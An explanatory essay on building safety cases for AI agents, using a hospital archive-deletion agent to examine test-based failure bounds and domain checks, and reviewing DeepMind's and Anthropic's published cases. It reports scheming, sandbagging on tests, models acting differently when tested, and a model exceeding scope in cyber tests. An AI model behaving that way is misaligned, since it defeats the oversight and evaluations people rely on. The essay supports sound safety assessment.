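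Engineers in dangerous industries justify such decisions with a safety case, a method that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case has four parts. The claim is a statement about the system, such as "the agent wrongly deletes at most one file in 1,000". The context is the conditions under which the claim should hold, here this archive, this version of the agent and the coming year. The evidence might include test results, design documents and records of past incidents. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim in that context.

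The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, because it rests the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The hospital would make the same mistake if it attached a report on 3,000 test deletions to a claim about its archive and left out the transfer, which is the explanation of why the test files resemble the archive's files.

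### When is a failure rate enough?

The top claim in a safety case usually states a limit on how often a system causes harm over a stated use. For many uses, that is enough. Suppose the agent makes 200,000 deletions a year, 0.1% of them are wrong, and restoring a file from its copy costs $50. The hospital should expect about 200 mistakes a year, costing about $10,000 to reverse. If the mistakes are independent, the yearly cost will be between about $8,600 and $11,400 in 19 years out of 20. The hospital can budget for that or insure against it, and it doesn't matter which deletions go wrong.

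The scans are different because losing them would be a single large loss, and no payment would bring back the image that shows when a tumour first appeared. An insurer could spread the financial cost over 1,000 hospitals, but if the hospitals all use the same agent, one fault could make them all claim in the same week.

Even when failure would be catastrophic, a failure rate can be sufficient evidence if it is low enough. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours. If the hospital knew that its agent wrongly deleted an only copy less than once in a billion attempts, it would have little reason to study this deletion, but it is difficult to establish that the rate is that low.

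Some safety goals aren't stated as rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Engineers can meet this goal by building the system so that at least two things must go wrong before anyone dies. The hospital's equivalent would be a rule that the agent can't delete a file unless a second copy exists.

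### How much can a run of successes show?

Suppose the agent made no mistakes in its 3,000 test deletions. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of n successes in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 3,000 trials the bound is 0.1%. But if only 30 of the test files had no other copy, the bound for files like the scans is 9.5%. The other 2,970 successes can lower that figure only if someone argues that the agent treats both kinds of file alike. To lower it to 0.1% by testing alone, the hospital would need 3,000 successes with files that have no other copy.

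The amount of testing required soon becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examines the reliability demanded of such software, such as a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. By the formula above, showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ for one-hour missions takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need about 342 years.

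Butler and Finelli also considered ways to avoid so much testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers remove faults, but they found that these models need too much testing as well. Another approach is to have two teams write separate programs for the same job. If each program fails once in 10,000 uses and the failures are independent, they will fail together once in 100 million uses. But checking independence at that level requires measuring how often they fail together, which takes about 300 million trials. The hospital would have the same difficulty if it used a second AI model to approve each deletion, since both models might misread the same ambiguous label.

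In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. An engineer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees the program run for t hours without failing should give it a t/(t + s) chance of running another s hours without failure. After a year without failure, the engineer should therefore give the program only a 50% chance of running a second year without failure. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

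AI developers have an advantage over the engineers of 1993 because they can easily run millions of simulated tasks. Three million simulated deletions without a mistake would put the bound on the error rate at one in a million. But that bound applies to the simulated files, so the hospital would still need an argument that its own files resemble them.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues at City, University of London later developed a partial answer called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and no assessor can justify all of those. In the conservative version, the assessor states one or two beliefs that they can defend. The calculation then uses whichever full set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs gives the worst result.

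Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program contains no fault that could cause a certain failure. In the worst case, the other 10% of the probability sits on a single failure rate p. After n successes, the chance of failure on the next trial is then

0.1p(1 − p)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ).

The expression is largest near p = 1/n, because a higher failure rate would probably have shown up in testing and a much lower rate would do little harm. With 3,000 successes, the largest value is about one in 76,000. For an assessor who is only 50% sure, it is one in 11,000, and for an assessor who is 1% sure, it is about one in 1,100.

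Most of the improvement comes from the assessor's initial belief, so that belief needs its own evidence. For a short conventional program, the evidence could be a mathematical proof or a line-by-line review. Such evidence is much harder to find for a large neural network, which nobody expects to be right on every possible input. The method may therefore be more useful for a small program that sits between the agent and the archive and blocks the deletion of any file that has no second copy. An assessor could reasonably be 90% sure that such a program has no fault.

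### Forecasting rare failures

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed another way to go beyond the number of trials tested. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model would respond with a specified bad behaviour, even if that probability is too small for the behaviour to appear in the test. They found that the highest probability in a set of queries rises in a regular way as the set grows, so they can extrapolate to larger sets.

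For example, suppose the highest probability of a bad response to any one query is 10⁻⁸ among 1,000 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 10,000. In the pattern Jones and colleagues fit, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10⁻² among 100,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among a million. A developer who had seen no bad responses would then have good reason to expect some after release. The researchers could forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

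This helps a developer decide whether to release a model to millions of people. It assumes that future queries come from the same population as the tested ones, and it forecasts how bad the worst query will be without identifying that query. The hospital can't use it to find out whether the 40,000 scans are the exception.

### An argument for one deletion

To support this deletion with its test results, the hospital would need something like the following argument.

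1. The agent is the same system that the hospital tested.
2. The deletion lies within the range of deletions tested.
3. Among tested deletions that resemble it, the error rate is low enough for the harm at stake.
4. Nothing selected this deletion because the agent was likely to get it wrong.
5. The agent behaves in the archive as it did in the test.
6. If the hospital can't establish these points, it has a safe alternative to going ahead.

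A safety case would have to show that the hospital is using the same system that was tested. The hospital can record a digital fingerprint of the software, along with the model's version, its instructions and the tools it may use. The fingerprint won't cover a model that runs on the supplier's computers, where the version can change without notice. An installation can also be incomplete. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers, which led to more than four million orders in 45 minutes and a loss of over $460 million (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). A test of the new software would have revealed nothing about the old code on the eighth server. AI developers have had similar lapses. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier,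 an automatic filter for dangerous content, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

A strict reading of this premise would be unworkable because suppliers constantly update their products, and every update would invalidate the evidence. A looser reading requires someone to argue that a given change is too small to matter. Rerunning the 30 tests with only copies would be an easy first step, but it would detect only a large change.

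To show that a deployment or action is inside the tested range, a safety case would have to list the conditions that affect the agent's errors, such as file type, number of copies and batch size, and the values of each that the tests covered. The list will include only conditions that someone thought of. The tests may also have covered large batches and batches of only copies, but never a large batch of only copies. And someone has to classify the case at hand correctly, which was the weak point in *Ortiz*, where nobody could be sure how many people had left DNA on the gun.

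A safety case would have to show **a low enough local error rate**. How low depends on what a mistake would cost and what waiting would cost. Suppose the hospital values the loss of the scans at $50 million, and storing them for another year costs $2,000. Deleting them is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below 2,000/50,000,000, or one in 25,000. Showing that by testing alone would take about 75,000 successful deletions of similar files. The hospital has only 30, so it should pay for the storage.

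Even after 75,000 tests, the hospital wouldn't know which deletions count as similar unless it knew how the agent works out whether a file has expired. For example, if the agent reads a date that every department writes in the same format, the file's department probably makes no difference.

A safety case has to show that the action wasn't selected in a way that makes failure more likely. Access logs can show who made the request and whether it came from the usual schedule or from an email that an outsider might have written. But even without anyone intending it, errors can be much more common among the agent's proposals than among all its judgments. Suppose the archive holds a million files, of which 1,000 have expired, and the agent correctly identifies all 1,000 but misjudges 0.1% of the rest. It will propose to delete 1,999 files, including 999 that the hospital has to keep. Although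 the agent judges 99.9% of files correctly, about half of its proposed deletions are wrong. To measure how often proposals are wrong, the hospital must therefore test proposals rather than files picked at random.

A safety case would have to show that the agent behaves the same way outside the test, since some models can tell a test from real use. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety arguments, raised this awareness in March as a possible weakness in Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The hospital could build its tests from past work and compare the agent's behaviour in them with its behaviour in ordinary use. Agreement between the two would reassure the hospital about ordinary deletions. It would be weaker evidence about a system that behaves differently only when the stakes are unusually high, because ordinary use contains few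 such occasions. This worry applies much more to an agent that can plan than to a program that only reads dates.

Making tests realistic can also make them dangerous. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is about 11% to 35%. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Testing without internet access is safer, but it provides less evidence of how the model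 would behave with that access.

A safety case has to show that there is a safe alternative to letting the agent act. The hospital could ask an archivist, or move the scans to a locked folder for a year before erasing them. It should test these alternatives, for instance by checking that staff can recover files from the folder. An archivist who has to approve 300 deletions a day will soon approve them without looking. Stopping is not always safe either. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and one that controls a ventilator can't simply decline to act.

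The locked folder is the hospital's best option because it makes the deletion reversible. A failure rate is once again enough to decide, and the hospital no longer needs to be sure about this batch.

### Doubts about the premises add up

If a premise is false, the deletion may still be correct, but the tested error rate no longer supports it. Let e be the local error rate if the first five premises hold, and let d₁ to d₅ be the chances that each is false. The chance of a wrongful deletion is then at most

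e + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅.

With a 1% doubt about each premise, the hospital can't claim an error rate below 5%, even if e is one in a million. The 5% is an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower. To reduce that limit, a safety reviewer should usually work on the weakest premise instead of adding more tests of the same kind.

A safety case can support one deployment more easily than one deletion. Before letting the agent delete anything, the hospital could have it propose deletions for several months while an archivist decides each case independently. If the first 3,000 proposals contain no serious mistake, the failure rate for this archive is below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. The trial uses the same agent, files and staff as the deployment, so most of the premises hold while it runs. They must also hold afterwards, when the agent can delete files and the archivist may stop checking.

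### How much does a domain check help?

A domain check can automate part of the argument by accepting some inputs and sending the rest to a person. Suppose 95% of an agent's inputs lie inside the tested domain, where the agent errs 0.1% of the time, and 5% lie outside, where it errs 20% of the time. The check accepts 98% of the inputs inside the domain but also 5% of those outside it. The table shows the results for a million inputs.

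| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Errors without the check | 950 | 10,000 | 10,950 |
| Inputs the check accepts | 931,000 | 2,500 | 933,500 |
| Errors among accepted inputs | 931 | 500 | 1,431 |

The check lowers the error rate from 1.1% to 0.15%, but a person has to handle 6.65% of the inputs. That would be an excellent trade for most businesses.

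About a third of the remaining errors (500 of 1,431) come from outside inputs that the check missed, although these make up only one accepted input in 373. The agent still has a 20% chance of getting each of these inputs wrong, because the check only makes them rarer. The 0.15% figure is therefore too low for an accepted input that looks unusual.

The 0.15% also depends on the mix of inputs. If half of them came from outside the domain, the error rate among accepted inputs would be 1.1%, as high as it was originally without any check.

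The hospital would also have to measure how often the check accepts inputs from outside the domain. If it tried 200 such inputs and the check accepted ten, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 3% to 9%. Those 200 would have to represent everything outside the domain, including kinds of file that nobody has thought of. The rate is the least reliable number in the calculation, and it matters most when the action is irreversible.

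### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Published safety cases for frontier AI concern much larger risks than those of a hospital archive, and reviewers have found many of the same gaps in them. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do this, DeepMind argued, a model would need both situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. It presented tests as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

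Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the case. They praised its clear structure and its openness about possible weaknesses. But they could not tell whether the "system" was the language model alone or the model with memory, tools and filters. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. Without those details, nobody can check whether the case supports a particular use.

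The reviewers judged the evidence to be moderate confirmation that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but the same evidence was only weak confirmation that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

A clear test result can be weak evidence. In a made-up example, a model without the dangerous ability fails the tests 95% of the time. A model with the ability fails them 60% of the time, either because the tests differ from real work or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Failure is only about 1.6 times as likely for the model without the ability, so an assessor who began with even odds would be 61% sure, after seeing a failure, that the model lacked it. Barrett and colleagues declined to publish such numbers because they found them too subjective, but they objected that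 DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

They also challenged the premise that severe harm would require exceptional stealth. Knight Capital's loss and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a security company's update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, each came from a single faulty deployment. In both cases, nobody hid anything, the staff had access to an important system, and the usual controls failed.

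CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's $460 million loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which is a single incident with losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both events were accidents, so they show little about how easily someone could cause such harm on purpose and escape detection. But they do show that one approved change can cause major losses. A model that had made 10,000 harmless changes to a company's software would have a very good average, but its next change could still cause severe harm.

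The gaps in DeepMind's safety case would need filling before anyone relied on it for a particular use. DeepMind could fairly reply that the reviewers held a research paper to the standard of a deployment decision. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the company used the case to decide on deployment.

### Evidence from how a system was built

Feakins and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, with the kind of evidence frontier safety cases use. Developers tend to test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because they found no serious problem. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and tests are only part of the evidence.

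Evidence about design can support claims about instances that nobody tested. An engineer who knows the strength of a metal can calculate whether a wing will survive a gust stronger than any in the test flights. A list of successes can't supply this kind of evidence. Aircraft makers can use design evidence to support claims of failure rates too low to confirm by flying.

It is less clear that AI developers can do the same. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer could change how it trains a model to limit knowledge useful for weapons. The developer would still have to test whether the change had worked, because nobody can yet calculate from a model's training how it will respond to a new request, the way an engineer can calculate the load on a wing. Design evidence is stronger for the parts around the model. If the hospital's storage system physically prevents anyone from erasing a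 file for a year, that holds for every request, including ones that no tester imagined.

A developer also can't write a complete case for every customer. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on how people prompt them and which tools are connected to them. The developer might supply evidence about the model, while the hospital adds the argument about its own archive. The developer would then have to disclose enough about its tests for the hospital to compare them with its own files.

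### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates reversible from irreversible harm by misaligned models (models with goals or behaviour their developers don't want). It argues that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from most reversible threats, and makes a separate argument about irreversible threats from use inside the company. The safeguards it describes include monitoring that examines a model's actions afterwards and measures that can block an action. Monitoring after the fact may be fast enough for a reversible threat, but only blocking can stop a single irreversible act.

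The report's claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" instead of numerical limits. This is probably more honest than giving a precise figure, since testing can establish so little about very rare events. But it also makes the claims hard to combine, because readers may disagree about how likely it is that two "somewhat unlikely" things both happen.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic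 could have vetoed publication, although it required no redactions.

An argument from limited capability avoids the need to infer from an average to a single action. If a model can't carry out a certain kind of attack at all, no action it takes will be a successful attack of that kind, so nobody has to ask which reference class the next action belongs to. However, developers still have to infer the inability from tests.

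The argument from inability also stops holding as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that danger. A developer that can no longer make this argument will have to rely more on the premises about behaviour and safeguards, which METR considered the weaker part of the case.

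### Does this ask too much?

One could object that no industry requires a safety case for each action. Regulators approve a type of aircraft, not each flight, and a hospital doesn't demand a six-step argument before an archivist throws away a box. An agent may take millions of actions a year. If each one needed its own safety case, nobody could use agents, and people would keep doing the same work, possibly with higher error rates. Because of the reference class problem, a determined critic could also always find some way in which the case at hand differs from the tested ones.

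The objection is convincing for the 200,000 deletions that staff can reverse. It is less convincing for the scans, because testing can't establish a rate low enough to make a separate argument unnecessary. Aviation also supplements rates with checks on individual flights. Before each flight, the crew check that the weather, the weight and the state of the aircraft are within the limits for which the regulator approved the type. This quickly confirms that the flight is inside the tested domain, and it works because engineers wrote down the limits beforehand.

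The hospital could do something similar with a reasonable amount of work. If 1% of its 200,000 deletions a year involve an only copy, that is 2,000, or about eight each working day. A small program could find these by counting copies, without relying on the agent's judgement, and an archivist could review eight a day properly. The hospital could let the other 198,000 go ahead based on the agent's average test results.

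This works because a deletion is a single step that a simple program can recognise, but other serious harms have no such step. Anthropic's report has a separate claim about "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model would do slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. Suppose a model doing safety research left out one useful experiment in each of 1,000 projects. A project with one experiment missing looks normal, so a reviewer could approve every project and the research as a whole would still suffer. To detect this kind of harm, the company would need an aggregate result comparing the average quality of the work with what the model can do.
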